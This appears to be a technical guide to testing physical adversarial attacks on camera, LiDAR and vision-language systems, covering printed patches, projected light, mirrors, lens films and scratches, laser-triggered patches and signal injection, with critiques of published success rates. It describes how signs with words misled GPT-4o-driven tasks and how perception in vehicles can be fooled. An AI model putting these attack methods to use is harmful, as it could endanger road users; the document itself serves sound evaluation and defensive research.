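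Lu, Yu and colleagues concluded the opposite, that position hardly matters, after a real robot failed three tasks in three trials each with the patch in different places. That is too few trials to weigh against 400 simulated runs for each position and model, and the patch may still fail in places they didn't try.

The patch's position can also determine what goes wrong. In six tasks with two objects to move, Liu, Lin and colleagues put the patch under the second object. The robots completed 7 of 300 runs, and in 265 of the 293 failures they had handled the first object correctly. This fits the claim that an attacker can choose which object the robot mishandles, but a robot that tends to fail late in a task would produce the same pattern. Repeating the tasks with the patch under the first object and counting these failures again would distinguish the two explanations.

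The attacker in this scenario also needs a reason to use a patch, because someone who can lift a bowl and slide a 25 cm print beneath it can just as easily take the bowl away. A more plausible attacker supplies a printed mat before anyone sets the table, but cannot control where the bowl ends up.

### Stripes in front of stereo cameras

Some vehicles and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. If the cameras are $B$ metres apart, a point $Z$ metres away appears shifted by $fB/Z$ pixels between the two pictures, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. The system matches the pictures, measures the shift and works out $Z$. On evenly spaced stripes it can match a stripe to its neighbour. For stripes $P$ metres apart on a board that faces the cameras, this adds or removes a shift of $fP/Z$, and the system calculates

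$$Z' = \frac{fB}{fB/Z \pm fP/Z} = \frac{B}{B \pm P}\,Z$$

With cameras 30 cm apart and stripes 7.5 cm apart, a board 15 metres away seems to be at 12 or 20 metres. The proportional error depends only on these two spacings, so it stays the same as the vehicle approaches, provided the cameras can still tell the stripes apart.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of this weakness by Sara Rampazzi's team and two universities in Japan. They found it in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In the driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger a response such as braking.

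An attacker who projects light onto the target belongs to a different class. But the team also found that a small pattern can be enough, and Rampazzi points out that a striped fence can cause the error without any attacker, so an attacker could put up a striped board. By the geometry above, the board would distort its own apparent distance, which might make a car brake for it but wouldn't make an untouched lorry seem farther away. The University of Florida gives no success rates, distances or light levels, so the tests show that the weakness is widespread but not how often it causes an error.

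### Words and learned patterns at an angle and in poor light

Readable words and learned patterns probably fail for different reasons. Words stop working when the model can't read them. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, letters 10 cm high are 20 pixels tall at 5 metres but only 5 pixels tall at 20 metres. Tilting a sign squeezes the letters but doesn't change the message as long as the model can still read it. The maker of a learned pattern can rely on it only within the range of views used to design it.

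The evidence doesn't yet show which of the two tolerates more variation. For learned patterns, Brown and colleagues give their advice about 20 degrees without reporting a success rate at each angle, and Wang, Han and colleagues kept the print facing the camera. Liu, Lin and colleagues varied brightness and contrast while designing their patch but turned that variation off for the simulated tests.

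Burbano and colleagues tested signs with words on them by adding artificial rain to their pictures. The attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 91% to 80% in the police-car task and barely changed in the landing task. On InternVL, it rose by about 10 percentage points in both tasks. They give no figures for rain without a sign, so the rise may be because InternVL makes more errors in rain even when there is no attack.

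They also tried a learned patch on the landing task. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture and 40% when it covered 64%, compared with 52% to 71% for worded signs. But they tested the patch on a third model, LLaVA-V1.6, which they did not test with the signs. The robot-arm results also show that a patch covering 5% of the picture can succeed against other kinds of model.

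Nobody appears to have compared a worded sign with a learned patch of the same size, with the same camera positions, lighting and model, so for now a tester has to measure both.

### Placement tests to run

The tester should first map every place where the attacker could put the object. If the attacker can choose the exact spot, the tester should use the result from the spot where the attack works best, finding that spot in one set of runs and measuring the attack there in a fresh set. If the attacker can only leave the object somewhere nearby, the tester should average the results over the spots where it might end up.

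At each spot, the tester should run the camera's whole approach, or the robot's whole task, and record what share of the picture the object covers in each frame. In further runs, the tester should hide a quarter and then half of the object, change the background, and tilt and shade the object. If the object is a sign with words on it, some runs should also include a genuine sign with the opposite message. Burbano and colleagues show one case in which GPT-4o followed the attacker's sign even though a real stop sign was also in view.

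These comparisons separate the possible causes of an error:

| Added to the scene | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The system's ordinary errors |
| A blank board of the same size in the same place | The effect of hiding part of the scene |
| A random pattern, or unrelated words in the same colours | The effect of being conspicuous |
| The right words in plain black on white | The effect of the message without chosen colours |
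| The attack in an arbitrary place | How much the attacker gains by choosing the spot |

If the attacker targets one particular object, the tester also has to record which object the robot mishandled. If the robot moves the patched bowl correctly and then drops the cup, it has failed its task, but the attack on the bowl did not succeed.

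## Testing against an attacker who controls the light or reaches the camera

An attacker with a projector can alter how a sign looks without leaving anything behind on it. An attacker who reaches the camera doesn't need the sign, because anything covering the lens moves with the camera. Both can avoid some of the changes in distance, angle and light that weaken a printed pattern. However, the projection has to be bright enough to show up in daylight, and interfering with a camera requires touching it, getting near it or hitting it with a beam.

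### Projected light competes with daylight

A surface reflects a fixed share of the light that falls on it. If $E_a$ is the ambient light, $E_p$ the projected light and $\rho$ the share that the surface reflects, the camera receives light in proportion to

$$I = \rho\,(E_a + E_p)$$

A projected pattern is visible only because some parts of the surface get the extra light and others don't. The contrast between a lit part and an unlit part of the same colour is

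$$\frac{\rho\,(E_a + E_p)}{\rho\,E_a} = 1 + \frac{E_p}{E_a}$$

The reflectance cancels out, so a brighter sign doesn't help. Only the ratio of projected to ambient light matters.

Suppose a projector adds 500 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface) to part of a white sign. The camera records brightness in proportion to the light and sets its exposure so that the rest of the sign has a pixel value of 100 out of 255.

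| Ambient light | Contrast | Level of the lit part |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lux, a dim room | 6.0 | 255 (the maximum) |
| 600 lux, a well-lit room | 1.83 | 183 |
| 3,000 lux, a dull day | 1.17 | 117 |
| 60,000 lux, direct sun | 1.01 | 101 |

In direct sun, the brightest and darkest parts of the pattern differ by only one brightness level, and sensor noise can easily be larger. If the projector's beam spreads, the pattern also gets weaker with distance. At twice the distance, the beam covers four times the area, so each part gets a quarter of the light.

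Dark surfaces are also an obstacle. Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, point out that projecting light can only add to what is there, so an attacker can't use it to turn a dark colour white. Strictly, the limit is how much light the projector can supply. If red paint reflects 5% of green light and white paint reflects 80%, the red paint looks as bright in green as the unlit white beside it once the projector supplies 15 times the ambient green light. White light with that much green in it would measure 1,500 lux in the dim room and 45,000 on the dull day. A sticker avoids this problem because it covers the paint.

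The published range of ambient light in which projector attacks work is correspondingly narrow. *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that tests had found an earlier projector attack on objects effective only up to 120 lux. At 3,000 lux, the same projector's ratio $E_p/E_a$ would be one twenty-fifth of its value at 120 lux. A projector attack on a road sign is therefore mainly a threat at night or in a tunnel, and a tester with only indoor results should not apply them to daytime traffic.

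### When plain white light does as well

Nichols and Jasper projected light onto toy figurines, one for each of ten categories, in front of a camera. A small research classifier estimated the probability of the correct category. For each test, they first moved the figurine to where the classifier recognised it best, then kept the camera, projector and figurine fixed.

They compared room light alone with three kinds of projection: plain white light, white light with one coloured square in a random place, and white light with a square whose colour and position a search program had chosen. Four figurines (car, bird, horse and ship) were recognised with near certainty in every condition. The table gives the average probability of the correct category for the other six.

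| Figurine | Room light | Plain white | Random square | Optimised square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Cat | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Deer | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Dog | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Frog | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Truck | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

For the cat and the frog, plain white light lowered the probability slightly more than the optimised square did. Optimisation lowered it by more than 0.05 compared with white light only for the dog. If Nichols and Jasper had tested only the first and last conditions, they could have credited optimisation with an effect that mostly came from adding light.

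However, the comparison is a little unfair to the optimised square. Its average covers all 200 pictures taken during the search, including the early guesses, while the other conditions have 20 pictures each. A real attacker would discard the early guesses and use the best square. To measure how much the search helps, a tester should pick the best square, then take as many new pictures of it as of the plain light.

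An earlier trial in the same paper had no white-light comparison. A projected spot cut the probability for a printed horse from 98% to 22%, and for a toy car from 89% to 43%. The projector can't produce black, so even the "dark" part of its picture added some light. Stray light may therefore have caused part of both drops.

A test with projected light needs at least these conditions:

- the projector off;
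- the projector on, but showing black;
- an even light that adds as much in total as the pattern;
- an unoptimised pattern with the same brightness and area;
- the optimised pattern.

Errors under plain light still matter, because an attacker who can cause them with a torch does not need a program to search for patterns. But they need a different remedy from errors that only optimised patterns cause. A system that fails under any bright light needs better handling of light in general, and a developer who trains it only on optimised patterns may leave this larger weakness in place.

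### Mirrors, shadows and flickering lamps

An attacker can also redirect sunlight instead of competing with it. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a test in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80 km/h. This result shows that the error can happen but does not give a success rate.

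A mirror casts more light on a sign when the sun is brighter. Suppose a sign receives 50,000 lux directly from the sun and 10,000 from the rest of the sky. A flat mirror that reflects 90% of the direct light adds 45,000 lux, for a contrast of 105,000 to 60,000, or 1.75. Our 500-lux projector produced a contrast of only 1.01 in the same light. A shadow has a larger effect than the mirror, because the shaded part of the sign receives only the 10,000 lux from the sky, one-sixth of what the rest receives. Under thick cloud there is hardly any direct light, so neither the mirror nor the shadow works. Testers should therefore start in darkness and add ambient light when testing a projector, but start in full sun and reduce the light when testing a mirror or a shadow.

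The sun also moves across the sky at up to 15 degrees an hour, so the spot from a fixed mirror 10 metres from the sign drifts by about 4 cm a minute. If the attacker needs the spot in one particular place on a sign 75 cm wide, someone has to adjust the mirror every few minutes. The attacker knows the sun's position for any date in advance but can't control the clouds, so the threat model needs separate entries for sun position and cloud cover.

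Other attacks exploit the way a camera reads its sensor. Most cheap sensors have a *rolling shutter*, which records the picture row by row instead of all at once. If a lamp flickers fast enough, the camera records some rows while it is on and others while it is off, so the picture has stripes even though a person sees a steady light. Gupta and Passerone describe GhostStripe, an attack that lights a traffic sign with flickering LEDs to produce these stripes. According to its developers, people can't see the stripes, while the recognition system consistently gets the sign wrong. A person standing at the sign therefore can't tell whether such an attack is under way, so the tester has to look at the camera's own pictures.

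An attacker can also aim a light at the camera to blind it. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) cites earlier work in which the power needed to blind a camera rose steeply with distance, so an LED worked only in the dark and within a few metres. Lasers reach further because their beams spread less. But Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded by the Beam*, note that earlier laser attacks on cars' cameras needed constant adjustment, which made them difficult to use in real time.

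### Films and scratches on the lens

A translucent sticker on the lens, such as the one that made a Tesla confuse traffic lights, puts the same blurred marks in the same part of every frame. Because signs move through the frame while the marks stay still, the attacker needs a pattern that works for many scenes.

A mechanic could also notice a sticker on the lens when the car is serviced. The scratch in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* is harder to spot because it looks like ordinary wear and causes a streak only when a bright, compact light shines through it. If that light is an approaching car's headlamp, the streak stays with that car from frame to frame.

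This attack targets a model that estimates distance from a single picture. On a public set of driving recordings, it made vehicles seem up to 32% closer or 36% farther away. A car 30 metres away would appear about 20 or 41 metres away. These are the largest shifts, measured in digital tests, so they are a poor guide to a typical encounter. In physical tests with scratched acrylic and glass covers, the errors were well above the normal variation in clean pictures.

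The attacker needs a few minutes alone with the car and never has to return. They design the scratch for vehicles that appear in roughly one region of the picture, but can't control whether a suitable light ever appears there. Testing only by day in dull weather could miss the attack completely, while testing only towards headlamps in the designed position would overstate it. The tester should report both how often the trigger occurs in ordinary traffic and how large the error is when it does.

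In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented a "perspective-shift" attack on cameras and LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, reports that the attacker has to stick a specific tape over the sensor. He adds that both sensors are within reach from outside the car, and that few owners check them for tape. His account contains no success rates, so for now it is evidence that the attack is possible, but not that it is likely to succeed.

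Judging by its name, the tape seems to shift where things appear to be. If a film turned all incoming light by one degree, an object 30 metres away would appear 52 cm to one side. The detector might still find every car and pedestrian, in which case a test that counted only missed objects would not detect the attack. Testers should measure position error at several distances for this kind of film.

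*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can mislead a LiDAR with ordinary mirrors, without touching the sensor. A LiDAR calculates positions as if its pulse travelled in a straight line, so if a mirror deflects the pulse to a wall and back, the sensor places the wall behind the mirror. As with a poster, the attacker chooses where the mirror stands but not the car's route.

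### A display in front of the lens

Han and colleagues replaced the film with a small transparent display, so the camera sees the road overlaid with coloured dots that can change. A second sensor, such as another camera or a GPS receiver with a map of signs, identifies the upcoming sign, and the display shows the pattern prepared for it.

They tested it on model signs 3 cm wide at up to 47 cm, which corresponds to about 12 metres for a full-size sign, and counted each frame as a trial. Against a sign classifier, the attack succeeded in every frame up to 600 lux, in 92.7% at 1,500 lux and in 88.7% at 3,000 lux. Against detectors outdoors, it was nearly perfect up to 600 lux and then declined. Even 600 lux is far above the 120 lux of the earlier projector attack, because the display sends light straight into the lens instead of losing most of it on the way to a sign and back.

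Han and colleagues report a success rate of over 80% at 60,000 lux, in direct sunlight. They put a dark filter in front of the display. The filter blocked about 90% of the light from the scene and none of the light from the display, so the pattern became about ten times stronger relative to the scene. A roadside projector can't dim the light from the scene in this way.

But the filter may have done more than that. Without the filter, patterns designed on the classifier and tried on a detector, Faster R-CNN, succeeded in 98.3% of frames at 120 lux and 33.3% at 600 lux. With the filter at 40,000 lux, about 4,000 lux still got through, so the success rate should have been well below 33%, but it was 45.1%. At 5,000 lux with the filter, it was 100%. Han and colleagues kept the camera's exposure fixed, so overexposure or glare might explain some of the errors. A run with the filter in place and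 the display blank would separate these effects from the pattern's, and a run with automatic exposure would show whether a normal camera compensates.

Their result for Google's commercial image recogniser is similarly hard to interpret without the same count for the clean model sign. The recogniser "failed" on 100% of the images in every condition, where failure meant any answer without "stop sign" among the top predictions, so the score never varied with light or pattern.

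Someone also has to attach the device to the camera. Han and colleagues concede that this can be difficult, and consider surveillance and authentication cameras more exposed. Their device worked only with the camera model they designed it for, so an attacker would have to redesign it for a different model.

### A patch that a laser switches on

Printed patches affect every car that passes, so somebody is likely to notice. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a roadside patch that does nothing until the attacker points a laser at one particular car's camera. Because of the camera's rolling shutter, the laser adds a coloured stripe to the picture, and the stripe and patch together cause the error.

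The laser attack assumes that the attacker owns the same camera model as the target and knows the detector. The attacker controls the patch and the laser, but not the ambient light, the car's speed or the angle at which the beam meets the lens. In digital tests with realistic noise, an older method that designs the patch for a fixed laser stripe succeeded 15.2% of the time. Designing the patch and stripe together raised this to 41.8%, and adding a model of how light scatters in the lens raised it to 94.4%. Testing a system with patches from the older method would therefore badly underestimate this attacker.

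The paper's main claim is a 91.9% success rate at 50 metres, compared with 59% at 7 metres for TPatch, an earlier attack triggered by sound. The 50 metres is the distance between the laser and the car, but the car has to be close to the patch. In a test with a stationary car, the patch had practically no effect from more than 12 metres away, where it became too small in the picture.

The figure also depends on how the frames were chosen. The car approached at 5 km/h, and the camera recorded about 300 frames in 10 seconds. Liu and colleagues took the best run of 50, 100 or 150 consecutive frames. The 91.9% comes from the best 50 frames, which cover less than two seconds, and leaves out the hardest of the three goals. The next table averages their results for the three detectors, each attacked with a patch designed for it.

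| Goal | Best 50 frames | Best 100 | Best 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Create an object | 83.3% | 64.3% | 44.4% |
| Change an object's label and box | 68.7% | 51.0% | 34.4% |

In one case, relabelling an object for the YOLOv5 detector, the three rates were 100%, 50% and 33.3%. All three use the same 50 successful frames, divided by 50, 100 and 150. Over the whole recording, the success rate must lie between 17% and 33%. An attacker may need only a short burst of successful frames, for example to make a car brake. If so, the test should define a burst of that length as success and count how many approaches contain one.

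Hiding worked much better than the other two goals. Liu and colleagues suggest that the green stripe itself makes a stop sign harder to detect. If so, the laser might hide the sign without a patch, as plain white light did in *Projecting Trouble*. Running the laser past a blank board would show whether the patch is needed.

For a stationary car, they report an average success rate of 88.4% for creating an object across four cameras, but this average includes runs with the laser off, where "success" means that the patch did nothing. With the laser on, the average is 79.0%, and rates range from 23.3% to 100% across combinations of camera and detector. The laser-off runs are a valuable control because they show that the patch stays harmless to other cars, but they belong in a separate column.

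Among the conditions that the attacker accepts, angle mattered more than distance. As the laser moved from 10 to 30 metres away, the average success rate fell only from 69.9% to 63.3%. It fell from 87.2% with the beam 15 degrees off the camera's axis to 35.2% at 45 degrees. The middle of three laser strengths worked best, because a stripe that was too strong or too weak failed to trigger the patch.

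Liu and colleagues also tested at 119, 758 and 2,237 lux and found the attack usable at all three levels. The brightest level is equivalent to a dull day, so these tests don't show whether the attack works in full sun. At 50 km/h, the success rate averaged 56% over the three goals, and they attribute the drop at higher speeds to poorer aim. Across speeds from 10 to 50 km/h, they report average success rates of 67.2% for creating an object and 51.6% for relabelling one. Both are higher than the best-150-frame rates at 5 km/h in the table above, which is odd if speed makes the attack harder. The tests probably differed in which detectors or frames they counted, so the speed results should not be combined with the others.

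### Signals that a sensor was not built to receive

A camera should respond to light, but its circuits can also pick up radio waves, and the motion sensor that steadies its picture can respond to sound. Security researchers call these *out-of-band* signals. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) describes attacks that use them as targeting the conversion from a physical quantity to an electrical one. TPatch is one such attack. It uses sound to disturb the stabilisation, which distorts the picture and activates the patch.

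Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks*, reviewed over 80 studies of attacks and defences involving deliberate electromagnetic interference, on devices from cars to heart implants. They write the voltage that a circuit measures as

$$V(t) = V_{true}(t) + T\big(V_{adv}(t)\big)$$

where $V_{true}$ is the genuine signal, $V_{adv}$ is what the attacker transmits, and $T$ describes how much of it gets into the circuit. This resembles the formula for projected light. The attacker adds something to a genuine signal and loses most of it on the way. Distance, angle and the casing of the device all affect $T$, and a well-earthed metal case generally lets in less than a plastic one.

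Jiang and colleagues distinguish attacks that disrupt a device from those that control it. An attacker may need only enough energy to spoil the picture to disrupt a camera, but to make it report a particular false object, they must also control the signal's strength and match its timing to the camera's internal clock.

That timing has to be precise. A camera that reads 1,000 rows 30 times a second spends about 33 microseconds on each row, so a sign 50 rows high takes 1.7 milliseconds to read. If the attacker's clock and the camera's differ by one part in ten thousand, the injected stripe drifts by about three rows a second. A stripe that starts in the middle of the sign drifts off it within about eight seconds. The attacker can't correct the drift without seeing the camera's output. Jiang and colleagues identify such feedback as missing from existing research.

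A researcher in a laboratory can usually see the camera's output. If they adjust the signal until the picture looks right, they have tested an attacker who can see it too. To test an attacker who can't, they have to adjust the signal without seeing the output and record long enough for the attacker's clock and the camera's clock to drift apart.

A tester also cannot try every signal. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, call the space of possible attack signals infinite. A test in which no attack succeeds therefore covers only the signals, directions and distances tried. Where possible, the tester should measure how much of the signal gets into the circuit at each frequency and from each direction. These measurements also give some idea of what a stronger transmitter could do.

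### Attackers who choose the moment or the pattern

"Triggered" can mean quite different things, depending on who supplies the trigger.

| Attack | What activates it | Must the attacker be there? | Can the pattern change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film on the lens | Nothing; it is always active | No | No |
| Scratch on the lens | Bright lights in the scene | No | No |
| Reflective patch | The victim's own headlamps | No | No |
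| Projected pattern | The attacker | Someone has to run or program it | Yes |
| Display over the lens | The device's own sensor, or the attacker | No, but the device must stay attached | Yes |
| Laser-triggered patch | The attacker's laser | Yes, within sight of the camera | Only the stripe |

Gupta and Passerone also describe a reflective patch that has no effect by day but causes signs to be misread at night, when a car's headlamps light it up. Like the attacker with the scratch, this attacker doesn't choose when the attack takes effect.

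An attacker who chooses the moment can wait for good conditions. Suppose a projector attack works on 80% of cars at night and 5% by day, with equal traffic in both periods. It succeeds on 42.5% of cars if left on all the time and on 80% if used only at night. The 80% rate applies to an attacker who will accept any victim, but one who has to stop a particular car at noon has a 5% chance of success.

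Choosing the pattern is a separate ability. Han and colleagues compared using one pattern for all signs with using a different pattern for each type of sign, on 1,000 routes of about 100 signs drawn from a real map. Switching patterns by sign type worked significantly better, which is consistent with the ordering of the fixed and responsive values. A test with only a fixed film on the lens would not have shown this gain.

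The gain depends on how reliably the attacker can tell which pattern to show. If the device recognises the sign correctly with probability $q$, the success rate is

$$q\,s_{right} + (1-q)\,s_{wrong}$$

where $s_{right}$ and $s_{wrong}$ are the success rates of the right and wrong patterns. Take 0.9 and 0.2, with 0.6 for the best single pattern (all invented). Switching pays if the device is right more than 57% of the time. At 80% it yields 0.76. Below 57%, a sensible attacker would stop switching.

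The attacker's device also has to respond in time. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in a fifth of a second. A device with that delay can adapt to a passing cloud or the next sign on the map, but not to a change in exposure from one frame to the next. Han and colleagues prepared their patterns in advance because they doubted that small computers could calculate new ones fast enough. An evaluator should therefore give the simulated attacker the measured delay rather than instant knowledge of each frame.

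### Questions for the evaluator

Whether an attack in this class is realistic usually depends more on what the attacker must physically do than on the neural network. Testers need to answer four questions before the first trial.

The tester should measure how long the attacker needs at the camera by timing someone who has not practised on the actual vehicle, including the time to align the film or device. The tester should also find out how long the alteration would last, because the success rate applies only while it is in place. A display might fall off in a car wash, or a mechanic might remove it at the next service, but a scratch lasts until someone replaces the cover.

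A projector needs a clear path to the sign, and a laser needs one to the camera lens. On a road, other vehicles, trees and the edge of the windscreen can block either. The tester should mark the places where an attacker could plausibly stand and measure how long each approaching car stays in view from there. An attack through a device's casing may not need line of sight, but the attacker must still be close to the device.

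**Can the attacker keep aiming at a moving target?** Suppose a car at 50 km/h will pass the attacker 3 metres to the side. The car moves across the attacker's line of sight at about 0.8 metres a second when it is 50 metres away, and about 4 metres a second when it is 10 metres away. If the aim lags by a tenth of a second, the beam misses by 8 cm at 50 metres and 42 cm at 10 metres. Standing further away can thus make it easier to aim at a fast car, until the beam's unsteadiness becomes the larger source of error. The tester should count approaches in which the beam misses as failures of the attack, because leaving them out measures only what happens when the aim is perfect.

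**Who would notice?** A driver, a pedestrian and a mechanic see different things. A projected pattern is visible to anyone near the sign, but a flickering lamp may look steady, and a reflective patch that looks dull at noon may be bright at night. The tester should ask people who don't know about the attack to look from where a driver, a pedestrian and a mechanic would be, in the lighting in which the attack would run, both while it is active and while it is not.

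The trials should cover the light levels at which the system normally operates, with the camera's automatic exposure on. For each level, the tester needs the error rate with the device absent, with it present but inactive, with plain light or an unoptimised signal of equal strength, and with the full attack. If the full attack doesn't cause clearly more errors than plain light, the tester has found a weakness to bright light but no measurable effect from the attacker's pattern.

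## Choosing the test conditions and where to run the test

In close-up shots from one recent set of photographs, printed patches succeeded 63% of the time from nearly straight ahead but almost never from far to the side. The choice of camera position therefore has a large effect on the measured success rate. Testers can limit their influence on the result by fixing the conditions, and the weight given to each, before the first trial.

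### Ranges and weights

The conditions to fix are those that the threat model marks as "accepts". Each one needs a range, such as 5 to 60 metres, divided into bands. Each band needs a weight, which is the share of actual use that falls within it. For a car, the weights can come from driving logs, traffic counts and weather records, and for a fixed camera from its own footage. If $w_b$ is the weight of band $b$ and $r_b$ is the attack's success rate there, the overall rate is

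$$ASR = \sum_b w_b\, r_b$$

The tester applies the weights only at this last step, so they can run as many trials in thick fog as in clear air and still report a rate for ordinary traffic.

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at NIST (2026) tested detectors in simulations of a car approaching a stop sign. They used three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height, and four degrees of obstruction, for a total of $3^5 \times 4 = 972$ scenarios. Fog and a low sun harmed the detectors most.

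A grid like this is good for finding weak points, but its plain average weights every condition equally, as if two thirds of traffic drove in fog and one third at night. Suppose a sticker works on 10% of approaches in clear air, 30% in light fog and 60% in thick fog (invented numbers). The plain average is 33%. If 95% of traffic drives in clear air, 4% in light fog and 1% in thick fog, the average weighted by traffic is 11%.

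Weather also changes which distances matter. Vassilev and colleagues calculate a comfortable stopping distance in metres as

$$sd = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f}$$

where $s$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction between tyre and road. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction, they get 25.84 metres on dry asphalt ($f = 0.75$) and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt ($f = 0.25$). In the simulation, however, they required the detectors to be confident of the sign by 25.55 metres in every kind of weather. A car that first recognises the sign at 30 metres passes that test in heavy rain, although it would need another 20 metres to stop comfortably on a wet road. The band of distances that counts should therefore move outward when the road is wet.

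Some conditions are also correlated. Drivers slow down in fog and switch on headlamps at night, so choosing speed, fog and headlamps independently would produce approaches that rarely happen. Sampling whole approaches from a driving log, with all their conditions, is safer. If nobody has the data to set the weights, the tester should publish the rate in each band so that readers can apply their own weights.

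### Sampling with a fixed attack

For a sticker, the tester must finish the pattern before testing and use the same one in every band. Redesigning it for each band would measure the responsive value, which applies to an attacker who can change the pattern, such as one with a projector. To test that kind of attacker, the tester sets the rule for choosing a pattern in advance, including any delay before the pattern changes.

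The next step is sampling. A full grid like the one with 972 scenarios shows how conditions combine, but each added condition multiplies the number of scenarios. A sixth weather property with three levels would have tripled it.

Changing one condition at a time takes fewer tests. *AdvScene* does this with nine properties of the camera, including its distance, angle and focal length. It uses 91 values of each property and three versions of each value with different noise, which gives 2,457 rendered pictures per scene. This traces the effect of each property in fine detail but misses combinations. A patch that works from far away and works at an angle may still fail when the camera is both far away and at an angle.

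Latin hypercube sampling varies all the test conditions at once, drawing a small set of combinations in which each level of each condition appears about equally often. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) used it to pick 100 combinations out of 5,400. This is enough to estimate the average effect of a condition if that effect is large. But the 9 kinds of weather and 5 camera paths form 45 pairs, and each pair appears only about twice in 100 draws, so the sample provides little information about how weather and camera path interact.

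### Photographs of real patches

A photograph of a printed patch includes the effects of the printer, the light and the lens, so nobody has to model them. The APRICOT collection, which Braunegg and others published in 2020, contains over 1,000 annotated photographs of printed patches in natural scenes. Each photograph records a single pose, distance, light and background, and can't show what the camera would have seen from a metre to the left. The patches are also older than current detectors, so a low success rate on a current model may only mean that the patches were designed for a different one.

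In a laboratory, testers can change one condition and photograph the scene again. In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020) placed a green vase behind a sheet of clear plastic, stuck a patch 5 cm wide on the sheet, and fixed the camera's exposure, focus and white balance. They tested all 20 combinations of five distances, two positions and two bulbs. For each combination, they took 500 frames and counted those in which the YOLOv2 detector found the vase. The table gives the total count for each bulb.

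| Bulb | Vase found, no patch | With a blank white patch | With the best optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halogen | 75.3% | 35.9% | 4.7% |
| LED | 80.0% | 71.3% | 43.5% |

The best patch had an attack gain of 71 points in halogen light and 37 in LED light, while a blank white paper patch had gains of 39 and 9. The pattern's advantage over the white patch was similar under the two bulbs, at 31 and 28 points, so the bulb mostly changed the effect of covering part of the vase. Without the white patch, a tester would have wrongly concluded that the pattern was far more effective in halogen light. Over all 20 combinations, the white patch had an average gain of 24.1 points, against 13.5 for one of the three optimised patches.

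The effect of distance is harder to interpret because the patch stayed about 13 cm from the camera while the vase moved back. The patch blocked a strip 6 cm wide at the vase's nearest position and 25 cm wide at its farthest, so it covered more of the vase as the distance grew. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero suspect that this explains the results beyond 10 inches. Also, because the vase was motionless, 500 frames of it are closer to one trial than to 500 independent trials.

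Even in this small set-up, the detector sometimes missed the uncovered vase. In LED light, it never detected the vase at the nearest position. In halogen light, it detected the vase in all 500 frames at 10 inches but in only 298 of 500 at 15 inches. A tester who assumes that the detector always finds the uncovered object would attribute such failures to the patch.

### Pasting the pattern onto a picture

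Software can paste a patch onto thousands of stored pictures in minutes. REAP, a benchmark that Hingun and others published in 2023, does this with real driving photographs and adjusts the patch to each photograph's geometry and lighting. Only the scenes are real, since software inserts the patches, although *AdvScene* lists REAP among collections of real captures.

In simulators, researchers often give the object a plain coloured area, like a green screen, and paste the pattern over it afterward. Phute and colleagues point out that if the program misjudges the corners of the area by a couple of pixels, the patch can look very different from one frame to the next, which a real patch wouldn't. They argue that this inconsistency makes attacks look stronger than they are. They also note that the pasted pattern doesn't respond properly to the light in the scene. A direct comparison published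 in May 2026 shows that pasting can overestimate or underestimate the effect of a real patch, depending on the view.

### Testing inside a reconstructed scene

That comparison comes from *AdvScene*, which tests patches in a digital copy of a real place. Its aim is to map a deployed patch's operational envelope:

$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

Here $\theta$ is one set of viewing conditions, $\Theta$ is the whole range under test, and $S$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. Once testers have the envelope, they can calculate the success rate for any use as the share of that use's weight that falls inside the envelope.

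The method starts with photographs of the clean scene from many sides. A technique called 3D Gaussian splatting turns them into a three-dimensional cloud of soft-edged, coloured blobs, which a program can render from new positions. The patch begins as a change to one picture, the *anchor view*. To move it into the scene, the program recolours the blobs on the target's surface and adds finer ones for the detail of the pattern, holding them close to a plane fitted to that surface. Only the anchor view shows how the patch should look, so in other views the program can only keep everything outside the patch unchanged.

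To test this, the researchers attached printed patches to seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a binder, a book and an envelope. They took about 305 photographs per scene, estimated the camera's position for each photograph of a patched object, and rendered the reconstructed scene from the same position. They also made a pasted version by warping the flat pattern to fit the view and laying it over a rendering of the clean scene. Each picture was one trial, which succeeded if an image classifier gave the label the attacker had chosen.

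| Distance | Angle | Photographed | Pasted | Reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
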